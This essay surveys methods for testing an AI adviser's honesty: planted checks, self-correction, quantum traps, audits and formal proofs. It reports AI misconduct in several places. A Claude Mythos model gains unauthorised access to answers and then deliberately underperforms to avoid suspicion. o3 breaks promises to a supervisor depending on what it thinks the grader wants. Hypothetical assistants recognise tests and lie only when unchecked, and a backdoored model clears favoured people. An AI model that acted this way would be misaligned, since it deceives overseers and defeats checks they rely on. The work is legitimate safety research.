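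Their example is a coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times. The company starts by putting the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, and assumes that a misaligned one would plant a security flaw in 1% of its programs. If the assistant passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. This is the earlier calculation with a slip rate of 1%. Kovařík and colleagues object that it treats the AI's behaviour as fixed, like the failure rate of a machine part. A misaligned assistant that recognised the tests would plant no flaws in them, so passing them should leave the company's estimate at 50%.

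The formula for an AI that can't recognise tests shows that the company's 1% figure depends on R. If R is 99, such an AI would fail about 1.1% of the tests, so the figure would be roughly right. If R is 9,999, it would fail about 0.1% of them and have about a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000. A perfect score would then lower the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 25%. The company therefore needs evidence about what the AI stands to gain and whether it can recognise tests, which a perfect score doesn't provide.

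Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations, and nobody has a reliable way to measure R for a real AI. The models can still help find the assumption a safety case depends on.

This analysis also applies to an AI that doesn't plan anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured replication rates during test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time.

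## Disguising the real question among the checks

The most encouraging results about testing a misaligned AI assumed tests that look exactly like real use, and nobody knows how to build such tests for most jobs. In some kinds of computing, however, a questioner can make checks indistinguishable from real questions, sometimes provably. The questioner can then use known-answer checks to draw conclusions about answers they don't know.

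### Planting solved tasks

Volunteer computing projects divide a huge calculation into small tasks and send them to thousands of strangers' computers. Some owners may return made-up results, to sabotage the project or to collect payment for work they haven't done. The project can guard against this by solving a few tasks beforehand and mixing them into each computer's batch.

Suppose a worker skips a share s of its tasks and invents the results. If it can't recognise the planted tasks, it does each of them with probability 1 − s, so it gets all k of them right with a probability of about (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − s)^k:

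| Share of work skipped | 10 planted tasks | 50 planted tasks | 300 planted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

The calculation is the same as for a random audit, but here the questioner chooses the checks before the worker answers, so the method fails if the worker recognises them. Reusing planted tasks saves effort, but workers who compare their batches will notice the shared tasks.

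The formula also assumes that the worker can't guess. Suppose the job is to find the secret key that turned a known text into a particular scrambled one, and each task is to try one key. The correct result is nearly always "not this one", so a worker that gave that answer without trying any keys would pass almost any randomly chosen check. Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed a remedy in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*. The questioner picks, say, ten keys at random from the worker's range, scrambles the known text with each, and gives the worker the ten results along with the real scrambled text. The worker must report every key that produces one of these eleven texts. The only practical way to find those keys is to try them, so a worker that tries half its range has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all ten.

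Planted keys also make sabotage risky, because a worker that wants to hide the real key can't tell whether a match it finds is real or planted. If it doesn't report one match out of eleven, it has a 1 in 11 chance of hiding the real key, and otherwise the questioner catches it.

Planted tasks, like random audits, rarely catch a single well-chosen lie. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001) compares planting tasks, or "spot-checking", with voting, in which several workers do each task and the questioner takes the most common result. Voting reduces errors exponentially as the number of workers per task rises, but it at least doubles the work and works badly when there are many saboteurs. Spot-checking requires less work, but its error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of work.

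As the checks accumulate, a saboteur must cheat less often to avoid being caught. Suppose a tenth of a worker's 1,000 tasks are checks, and the questioner throws out all its results after one failure. A saboteur does the most damage by falsifying about 1% of its results. It then has a 37% chance of passing every check, so on average about 0.37% of its results are false and accepted. With 2,000 tasks, it would do best to falsify 0.5%, and the average would fall by half.

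### Asking about a number without revealing it

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to get a reliable answer for any input from a program that is right on most inputs. Their method works for functions that are random self-reducible, meaning the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs.

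Suppose the program is meant to multiply a number by a constant and give the remainder after dividing by 101. This function, f, is linear: f(a + b) equals f(a) + f(b), as long as all sums wrap round from 100 to 0. The questioner doesn't know the constant and wants f(20). They pick a random number r from 0 to 100, say 63, and ask for f(83) and f(63). The program returns 41 and 8, and subtracting gives f(20) = 33. (The constant is 37, and 37 × 20 = 740 does leave a remainder of 33.)

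Because r is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so is 20 + r. Each query by itself is therefore a random number and reveals nothing about 20. Suppose the program gives a wrong answer only for the input 20. Asking for f(20) directly would always give a wrong result. With this method, the questioner asks about 20 only if r is 0 or 20, so the chance of a wrong result is 2 in 101.

More generally, if a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result computed from them is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with a new r each time and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to at most 0.12% with three attempts and 0.008% with five.

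Known-answer checks can establish that the error rate is below 1%. If the inputs come from a much larger range, the questioner can laboriously work out f for 300 random ones and compare the results with the program's answers. If all 300 match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence in the 1% bound. The sample is drawn from the whole range of inputs, unlike a set of questions the questioner happened to know about. Like a random audit, it would probably miss a single wrong answer among millions, but that hardly matters here because the final result doesn't depend on the program's answer to any particular question.

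The questioner may not need known answers. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), the tester asks a program for the value of a function f at two random inputs and at their sum, then checks that the three answers are consistent. A program that always returned 0 would pass, so a second test checks that raising the input by 1 changes the answer by the right amount. Similar methods work for multiplying whole numbers or matrices. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to search for more functions with the structure these tests need.

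### Backdoors, and advisers that connect the questions

Self-correction can also neutralise a hidden backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the American tax authority buys a model to identify fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker has secretly arranged for it to clear certain favoured people. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, because these people are a tiny share of taxpayers. The researchers proved that a questioner can neutralise such backdoors by combining a model's answers to random inputs, provided that the true answers nearly follow a linear rule or one of a few other mathematical patterns. The true answers about tax fraud may not follow any of these patterns.

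They also explain why it isn't enough to ask about slight variations of the same input, a technique called randomised smoothing. The maker could corrupt the answers to all the variations without much changing the model's overall accuracy. Each query has to look like a random draw from the whole population, even though the queries are related to one another.

The guarantee assumes a fixed program, which gives the same answer to an input whatever else the questioner has asked. But an adviser that sees both 83 and 63 can subtract them and learn that the real question is about 20. It can then add 5 to its answer for 83, making the final result wrong by 5. If it does this every time, the attempts will all agree, so taking the most common result won't help. The 300 checks won't help either if the adviser can tell a single test query from a pair.

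Sending the two queries to separate copies of the program solves this, as long as the copies can't communicate. Each copy then sees only random numbers. The questioner should also mix the checks in with the real queries, because otherwise a program that counts queries could answer correctly at first and give false answers later.

### Traps for a quantum computer

Quantum computers should be able to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time. For some of these problems, a customer with an ordinary computer can't check the answer either. Fitzsimons and Kashefi (2012), in *Unconditionally Verifiable Blind Quantum Computation*, devised a way for a customer to use a quantum computer without trusting the company that runs it, called the server. The customer needs only an ordinary computer and a device that prepares qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, one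 at a time.

In this type of quantum computing, the server links many qubits together and then measures them one after another. The program is a list of measurement angles. Before sending each qubit, the customer rotates it by a secret random multiple of 45 degrees, then adds the same rotation to the angle for that qubit. The server sees only the total, which is random for the same reason that 20 + r is. The customer also secretly reverses the meaning of about half the results, so the server can't interpret them.

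Some of the qubits are traps. The customer surrounds each trap with dummy qubits, which stop it from becoming linked to the others. The customer therefore knows what result a correct measurement of the trap will give. The server can't tell which qubits are traps, which are dummies and which carry the real computation.

This lets the customer use easy checks to test a hard computation. Anyone can predict the result for one isolated qubit, but to the server it looks like part of a calculation that no ordinary computer could reproduce, so the customer doesn't need a supply of hard problems with known answers.

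One trap gives weak protection, because a server that tampers with a single qubit out of 1,000 will probably miss it. Fitzsimons and Kashefi therefore encode the computation so that the server would have to disturb many qubits to change the result, and would very likely hit a trap.

*Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (Leichtle, Music and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler design for yes-or-no problems. The customer runs many rounds that look the same to the server. Some perform the real computation, and the others consist entirely of traps and dummies. If only one of 100 rounds is real, a server that tampers with a random round has a 1% chance of corrupting the answer without being caught. Leichtle and colleagues reduce this chance by repeating the real computation and taking a majority vote, so the server has to corrupt many rounds.

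Suppose 50 of the 100 rounds are real and the other 50 are tests, each with a 50% chance of exposing any tampering with it. To win the vote, the server must corrupt at least 26 of the real rounds without knowing which they are. *Optimizing Resource Costs* (van Dam, van Hooft and Wehner, 2026) explains that a cautious attack probably won't change the result, while an aggressive one will probably be detected. On perfect hardware, the server's best choice is to tamper with about 39 random rounds, which succeeds about once in 800,000 attempts.

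Without the repetition, a server that rarely cheats is hard to catch. *Where to Hide the Traps* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) considers a computation with one real round and 845 qubits, of which only 49 can affect the answer. Each test round contains one trap, always among those 49. If the server tampers in the same way every time, the customer needs about 670 test rounds to keep the chance of accepting a wrong answer to 1 in 1,000. If the server can choose when to tamper, about 98,000 test rounds guarantee the same limit.

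Experiments so far have been small. Barz, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental verification of quantum computations*, tested traps with four qubits made of light and got the expected results well over 90% of the time. Because real machines make errors, later designs let a few test rounds fail. Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues (2024), in *On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit*, ran computations with up to 52 measured points on a commercial 20-qubit machine. They prepared the secret qubits on the machine itself, so they had to assume that the company was honest and that the hardware's errors didn't depend on the secrets. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a faulty machine, but they exclude the possibility of a dishonest adviser.

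### What a disguise requires

For these methods to work, checks and real questions must appear to the adviser to come from the same distribution, and the adviser must not be able to work out which questions are real by linking them to one another. Learning the results of earlier checks could also reveal this, so Mohamed and Al-Kuwari's customer discloses no results until the end. Like Maschler's inspector, the customer can safely publish the probability of a check in each position, but not where the checks are.

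Open-ended advice rarely meets the first condition, because the content of a question shows how hard it is and who would ask it. A question about the capital of Peru could easily be a test, but one about whether to close a particular factory, with three years of accounts attached, probably comes from somebody who has to decide. The questioner can change the names, but not the facts on which the answer depends. No one knows how to mask a patient's symptoms with a random number and then remove its effect from the diagnosis. Rewording the question doesn't help much either, because an adviser that would lie about the factory can lie in response to every version. Randomised smoothing fails for the same reason.

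Separate copies make the second condition easier to meet with software than with a human consultant.

Encrypting the customer's questions wouldn't stop an AI model from lying. Some methods let a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, so a company could run the model without seeing the questions. But the encrypted calculation gives the same answers as the ordinary one, including any lies. Planted checks could show that the company had run the right model, but not that the model was honest. In the quantum case, the customer already has the correct program and lacks only the machine to run it, whereas someone who needs advice usually has no such program.

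Even some well-defined problems probably cannot be disguised perfectly. Fitzsimons and Kashefi cite a proof by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian that a customer with an ordinary computer cannot hide any NP-hard problem from a server with unlimited computing power, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard.

Large batches of similar cases come closest to meeting the conditions. Suppose a hospital asks an adviser to read 10,000 scans and already has biopsy results for 300 of them. If those 300 are typical and nothing in the files distinguishes them from the others, they work like 300 planted tasks. But if doctors ordered biopsies only after suspicious scans, a pattern that causes verification bias, the adviser could lie about the rest without being caught.

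## Whether honesty on checkable questions carries over to the rest

Even if an adviser can tell which questions are checks, it may answer the others honestly too, out of habit or because its training gave it a general disposition to tell the truth. A good score on the checks would then be evidence about its other answers.

### Why honesty might be the simpler rule

An honest adviser can report what it believes on every question. A selectively honest adviser must also judge whether the questioner could check the answer, decide whether a lie is worth the risk, and, if it is, invent one that fits everything it has said before. It has to keep updating its estimate of what the questioner can check, because questioners learn things, consult other people and order tests.

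Even if an adviser rarely misjudges which questions the questioner can check, its risk of being caught grows with each lie. Suppose it lies on 50 questions that it thinks the questioner can't check. If each independently has a 2% chance of being a check, the questioner has a 64% chance of catching at least one lie.

Simplicity could also affect the questioner's initial estimate of misalignment, which is all the questioner can rely on if the adviser never slips. A questioner who prefers simple rules could halve a rule's initial probability for each extra binary digit needed to write it down. If selective honesty takes five more digits than plain honesty, it starts out 32 times less likely, and a questioner who considered only these two possibilities would give it a chance of about 3%. If it takes 20 more digits, the chance is about one in a million.

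Nobody knows how to measure these lengths inside a neural network, and the difference may be small. An AI model that already tracks what its users know, to explain things at the right level, would need little more to use that knowledge for lying. The argument also doesn't count against the human simulator, which follows one rule on every question just as an honest adviser does.

The AI models that played customer-service agents had an incentive to lie selectively, but they didn't adjust their lying to how suspicious the customer was. This gives the simplicity argument some support.

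### A driving test for robots

If an agent's behaviour follows from a few fixed values, a short exam can be enough to predict it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to design a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot as aligned if whatever it does to satisfy its own values is also best by the person's values. Their main theorem assumes that the robot always does what is best by its own values, and that these values are a weighted sum of features the person also uses.

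Suppose a delivery robot cares only about how many parcels it delivers and how many pedestrians it frightens. Its owner thinks frightening one person is as bad as failing to deliver five parcels. The owner lists every risky shortcut the robot could take. The best shortcut the owner would refuse delivers two extra parcels for each person frightened, and the worst one the owner would accept delivers eight.

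The owner needs to ask about only these two shortcuts. A robot that would refuse the first and take the second must consider a fright as bad as losing between two and eight parcels, so it will agree with the owner about every other shortcut on the list. The same principle applies with more features. Each choice rules out some combinations of weights, and most rule out only combinations that other choices already rule out.

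Brown and colleagues proved that such tests work when the tester can ask the robot which of two courses of action it prefers. They also work when the tester can ask how much the robot values particular situations, and this takes at most as many answers as there are features. If the tester can design the test environments, watching the robot in two of them can be enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments.

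The robot in these proofs has no reason to be selectively honest, because its answers reflect the values it acts on and it is not trying to pass the exam. A robot that wanted the job could give the owner's answers in the exam and then frighten people once it was hired.

Even if a robot isn't strategic, when testers can see only which action it chooses in a given situation, a right choice doesn't prove that it is aligned, since it might choose differently next time. For such robots, Brown and colleagues offer only rules of thumb for picking informative situations, such as those in which the best action is much better than the average one.

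### Same behaviour, different beliefs

Knowing an adviser's aims may also not be enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances, because that depends on what it believes about those circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI wants patients to do well, has no hidden motive, and has learned exactly how well each treatment works for the patients it sees.

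Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The AI's beliefs about ordinary patients are compatible with at least two sets of beliefs about the new ones:

| Patients | Expected success of treatment A | Expected success of treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients with good blood pressure (40% of the total) | 50% | 100% |
| Ordinary patients with poor blood pressure (60%) | 33% | 33% |
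| Patients on the second drug, if the AI has one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, if it has the other | 80% | 40% |

The two sets of beliefs can differ because patients with naturally good blood pressure may be unusual in other ways that affect how a treatment works, such as their fitness. The existing data don't show how everyone else would respond once the drug had corrected their blood pressure. So nobody can tell from the AI's work with ordinary patients whether it will choose A or B for the new ones.

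Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice, and it depends partly on how common the new circumstances already were. If 90% of ordinary patients had good blood pressure and the success rates in the table's first row stayed the same, an AI that had learned from those patients would have to prefer B for the new ones. The same is true for any share above two-thirds.

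This result applies even to well-meaning advisers, so it makes competence as well as honesty harder to predict. The questioner therefore has reason to choose checks that closely resemble the real questions, whether or not the adviser might be lying. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions harmful or unfair.

### What training rewards

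The simplicity argument is weaker if training gives an advantage to models that keep track of whoever is judging them. Many AI models go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that works out what the grader rewards will do well on any task, including those where the grader is wrong and an honest model would lose marks. Over thousands of varied tasks, producing whatever the grader rewards could be both a simple rule and the one that scores highest.

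*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study how traits spread during post-training. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between having the trait and succeeding. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest, and a round of training adjusts the shares of honest and dishonest answers in proportion to their average rewards. If honest answers earn 0.6 and dishonest ones 0.5, the honest share rises from 50% to about 55%. If the rewards are swapped, it falls to about 45%.

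A trait can spread without being rewarded directly. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait still became more common when good actions tended to have it and less common when they tended to lack it. Honesty could spread in this way if honest answers also tend to be more accurate or more useful. An inclination to please the grader could also spread in this way, and it is about as closely linked to reward as a trait can be.

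Varied training might teach general honesty, since a model can't memorise a separate rule for every task, but *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that it also favours reasoning about reward. In that model, enough variety makes such reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

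Honesty also works across many tasks, and it gets as much reward as pleasing the grader whenever the grader is right. So which strategy a model learns depends a good deal on how often graders make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

When a grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest for its own reasons looks the same as one that is honest to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

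Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the automated grader used in its training rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but never showed an AI acting on this information, so neither model had an example to imitate.

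Putting this information in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might have disbelieved it or taken it for a test. Some models reacted this way when the researchers tried similar conflicts. One decided to follow the users' wishes because it thought graders would reward it for this.

The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both. They repeated the experiment with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. These are the shares of trials in which each model broke its promise:

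| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise in nearly 90% of trials. Believing that its grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. An examiner who tested only the copy with that belief might have thought it fairly trustworthy. In another test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to a regulator, the late version's behavior again depended far more than the early version's on what it thought the grader wanted.

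The researchers also tested preferences that have nothing to do with honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (fictional) European law. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training. On one question of coding style, switching the grader's preference changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the figure only from 2 points to 15.

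Of the experiments on this question, Højmark and colleagues' comes closest to the sceptic's adviser, because the late version of o3 had a reason to be selective. Training had rewarded it for satisfying graders, and it was honest or dishonest depending on what it thought they wanted. The experiment varied what the model thought the grader wanted, but did not test how it would behave if it thought there was no grader. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeking model to be unreliable in that situation, since it would have no approval to pursue.

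The figures come from a single training run and short coding tasks, and they don't describe the o3 that the public used, which had gone through safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That may mean that Olmo's training didn't make it reward-seeking, or that the documents failed to change its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own documents many times, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

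Other evidence suggests that models keep track of their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The simplicity argument assumes that continually modelling the questioner would add a lot of complexity, but a model that reasons like this already does much of that modelling.

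### Training honesty in one field and testing it in another

Early experiments on transfer mostly tested whether accuracy carries over, using models with no reason to withhold right answers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 became more accurate than a much weaker model after being trained on that model's answers, mistakes included. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions often prepared a model for hard ones nearly as well as training on hard ones did. These results are encouraging about errors that come from ignorance, but they don't address the sceptic's concern, which is that an adviser may know the right answer and have a motive to hide it.

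Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activity on easy questions could recover much of the models' knowledge about harder ones, even when their answers were wrong. But the models erred only because the researchers had trained them to. The errors served no other goal, and the models had no incentive to hide their knowledge from the classifier.

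Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested honesty more directly in an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that called for truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about risks and a dozen other traits. In one, a user preparing a blog post can't find a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the model cited earlier, and asks about it. A good answer withdraws the claim and offers only evidence that the user can check.

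The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared it with a model that had only the usual training. They tested both models on 53 tests that other people or teams had designed independently of the new conversations. The new model did better on 44 tests, with a statistically clear difference on 30 of those, and clearly worse on three. The tests on which it did better included MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues that separates lies from mistakes.

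To see how far the effect would spread, the researchers trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat a model given the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, the score rose from 14% to 40%, where higher means less cheating. The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't clearly improve on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the intended traits had improved scores on seven of them.

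Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suggest that their invented conversations may have been too low in quality to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

Health conversations and coding tests have little in common on the surface, so these results are good evidence that training can change something general. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders like honesty. Either would raise its score on a test it recognised as graded. Some of the tests, including MASK, give a model a reason to lie, which makes them more informative than those that don't. But to be selective in the sceptic's sense, a model would also need to believe that some of its answers would go unchecked.

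Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure dispositions besides reward-seeking, and it might help here. Researchers could use invented documents to convince a model that nobody grades its answers to a certain kind of question, and then grade those answers anyway. If a model trained to be honest about health stayed honest on these questions, the sceptic's case would be much weaker. The test would work only if the model believed the documents, and convincing it may become harder as models get better at noticing such interventions.

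### After the next update

Developers often retrain their models, so honesty also has to carry over from one version to the next. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model to give bad medical advice and found that most of its good behaviour outside medicine survived. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for an earlier model that hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning. Because the earlier model lacked reinforcement learning of any kind, the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general, not from training in good behaviour.

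*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) gives a worst-case example, in which researchers built language models that passed standard black-box tests of honesty, privacy and safety, then became severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update. The paper proves that such tests can't distinguish these models from ones that would stay well behaved, and finds that larger models can hide more of this behaviour. The models had no motive of their own to be selective, because the researchers had built them to change, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Even so, a questioner can't assume an updated adviser is still honest just because the previous version passed its checks.

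## Rules for using advice that do not depend on trusting the adviser

A questioner who can't establish whether an adviser is honest can still verify some answers after hearing them, ask for answers that are easy to check, compare answers with one another, or limit how much any answer can change a decision.

### Paying for the truth afterwards

Economists call the first approach costly state verification. Robert Townsend introduced it in 1979 to explain why lenders and borrowers use ordinary debt contracts. Suppose an entrepreneur owes a lender €60,000 out of this year's profits, which are €100,000 in a good year and €20,000 in a bad one. Only the entrepreneur knows which kind of year it was, but the lender can pay to inspect the books. If the entrepreneur pays the €60,000, the lender has no reason to inspect. The lender should inspect only if the entrepreneur says he can't pay, because he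 could profit only by lying about that.

The lender needn't check every claim of a bad year. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits are generally cheaper. Suppose the lender takes everything from an entrepreneur caught lying. In a good year, an honest entrepreneur keeps €40,000. One who falsely claims a bad year hands over €20,000 and keeps €80,000 if the lender doesn't check, but keeps nothing if the lender does. Checking half of these claims at random is enough to remove the gain from lying, the same threshold as in an inspection game.

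If a surgeon earns a fee for each operation, a patient can accept advice against surgery and get a second opinion on advice to operate. This works only if the patient knows which way the surgeon is tempted. A surgeon who wanted to avoid difficult cases would wrongly advise against surgery, and the patient would not get a second opinion.

### One test for two skills

A single check can sometimes reveal more than the item it covers. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, imagine a firm that wants to know how good a job candidate is at maths and coding but can test only one skill. The candidate knows both scores and wants the firm to think the total is as high as possible.

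If the firm decides in advance to test maths, it learns nothing about coding. If it lets the candidate choose the test, he picks his better subject, so the firm learns that score but only knows that the other is lower. It can learn both scores exactly by asking the candidate for the ratio of his skills and then choosing the test at random, with probabilities in that ratio. A candidate with 60 points in maths and 30 in coding should say "two to one". He then has a two-thirds chance of getting the maths test. If he scores 60 on it, the firm infers that his coding score is 30.

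Exaggerating one skill doesn't help him:

| Ratio of maths to coding he claims | Chance of a maths test | Firm's estimate of his total after a maths test | Estimate after a coding test | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (true) | 2/3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 to 1 | 5/6 | 72 | 180 | 90 |

If a candidate overstates his coding skill, the firm thinks too highly of him after a maths test, but he is also more likely to get the coding test, which exposes him. The two effects cancel exactly. The firm doesn't need to know how common each level of skill is, or even to promise to follow the probabilities for choosing a test, because once it believes the candidate, it expects to learn as much from one test as from the other.

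The method extends to any number of claims. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 claims that each add equally to its reward, and the questioner checks one at random and gives no reward if it is false. An adviser with 999 true claims and one false one has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being rewarded for all 1,000. On average, it gets the same reward as it would for making only the 999 true claims, so it gains nothing by lying. One check is enough because an adviser caught in a lie also loses its reward for the true claims.

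Whether this works depends on how the adviser's rewards combine. Suppose the job needs both skills, and the candidate's pay depends on the weaker one. To deter people who have only one skill from claiming both, the firm would always have to test both coding and maths, which it can't do with one test. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is impossible whenever a combination of skills is worth more than the sum of its parts, and possible when each skill adds less the more the candidate has of the other. An adviser that is rewarded only if every step of a plan looks sound is in the first of these cases, so its questioner needs more than one check.

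The penalty also has to matter to the adviser. In most of their analysis, Carroll and Egorov assume that a liar who is caught gets the worst possible outcome, such as the firm refusing to hire him, although their main conclusions still hold if the firm can only correct its estimate. They also assume that the candidate wants the firm to have a high opinion of him. The method fails if a strong candidate would rather pass for a weak one, for instance because his employer would then expect less work. And an adviser whose real aim is to get a particular factory closed may be willing to give up its fee for one successful lie.

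### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

An adviser's incentives stop mattering when the questioner can check the answer. Some answers can be checked even when there seems to be nothing to check. Suppose a questioner asks a program whether two diagrams of large railway networks, with stations numbered in no particular order, show the same network. If the program says yes, it can list which station in one diagram corresponds to which in the other, and the questioner can check that the lines match, but if it says no, it has no such list to show.

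In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described how to check the "no" as well. The questioner secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two diagrams, redraws it with the stations renumbered at random, and asks the program which diagram it came from. If the networks differ, a competent program can always tell. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram could equally well have come from either, so the program has only a 50% chance of being right. After 20 rounds, a false "no" has about a one in a million chance of going undetected.

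Unlike a known-answer check, this procedure tests the answer the questioner needs. It works even if the program can detect that it is being tested. This kind of program checking can expose a false answer even from a program that is wrong about everything else, whereas self-correction needs a program that is right on most inputs.

A machine-checked proof works for a much wider range of claims. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude's version took 11 days to write and runs to 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs. Because a program can check those lines, nobody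 has to read them or know anything about Claude's motives.

The questioner still has to trust the checking program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this trust is reasonable because the checker is a small piece of code that people have verified. If an AI model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Until recently, proving things about ordinary software took too much work to be a practical way of dealing with distrust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such proofs used to take years of expert effort. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years.

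### Proving the wrong thing

A valid proof establishes only its stated claim. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. An image decoder could have all these properties and still turn every photograph into a black rectangle, because the proofs do not cover whether the output is correct.

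A specification, the formal statement of what a program should do, can also leave out a requirement everybody took for granted. Suppose a questioner asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the adviser proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The questioner should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

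*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three problems that can arise when AI models write verified code. The checker may reject the proof, it may accept a proof unconnected to the intended specification, or the proof may match a specification that doesn't express what the user wanted. The paper proposes an automatic test for the second problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. The test requires at least one of the properties a program guarantees to refer to something defined in the separate specification. But a program that guaranteed a condition P would pass even if the specification defined P as "true" for every input.

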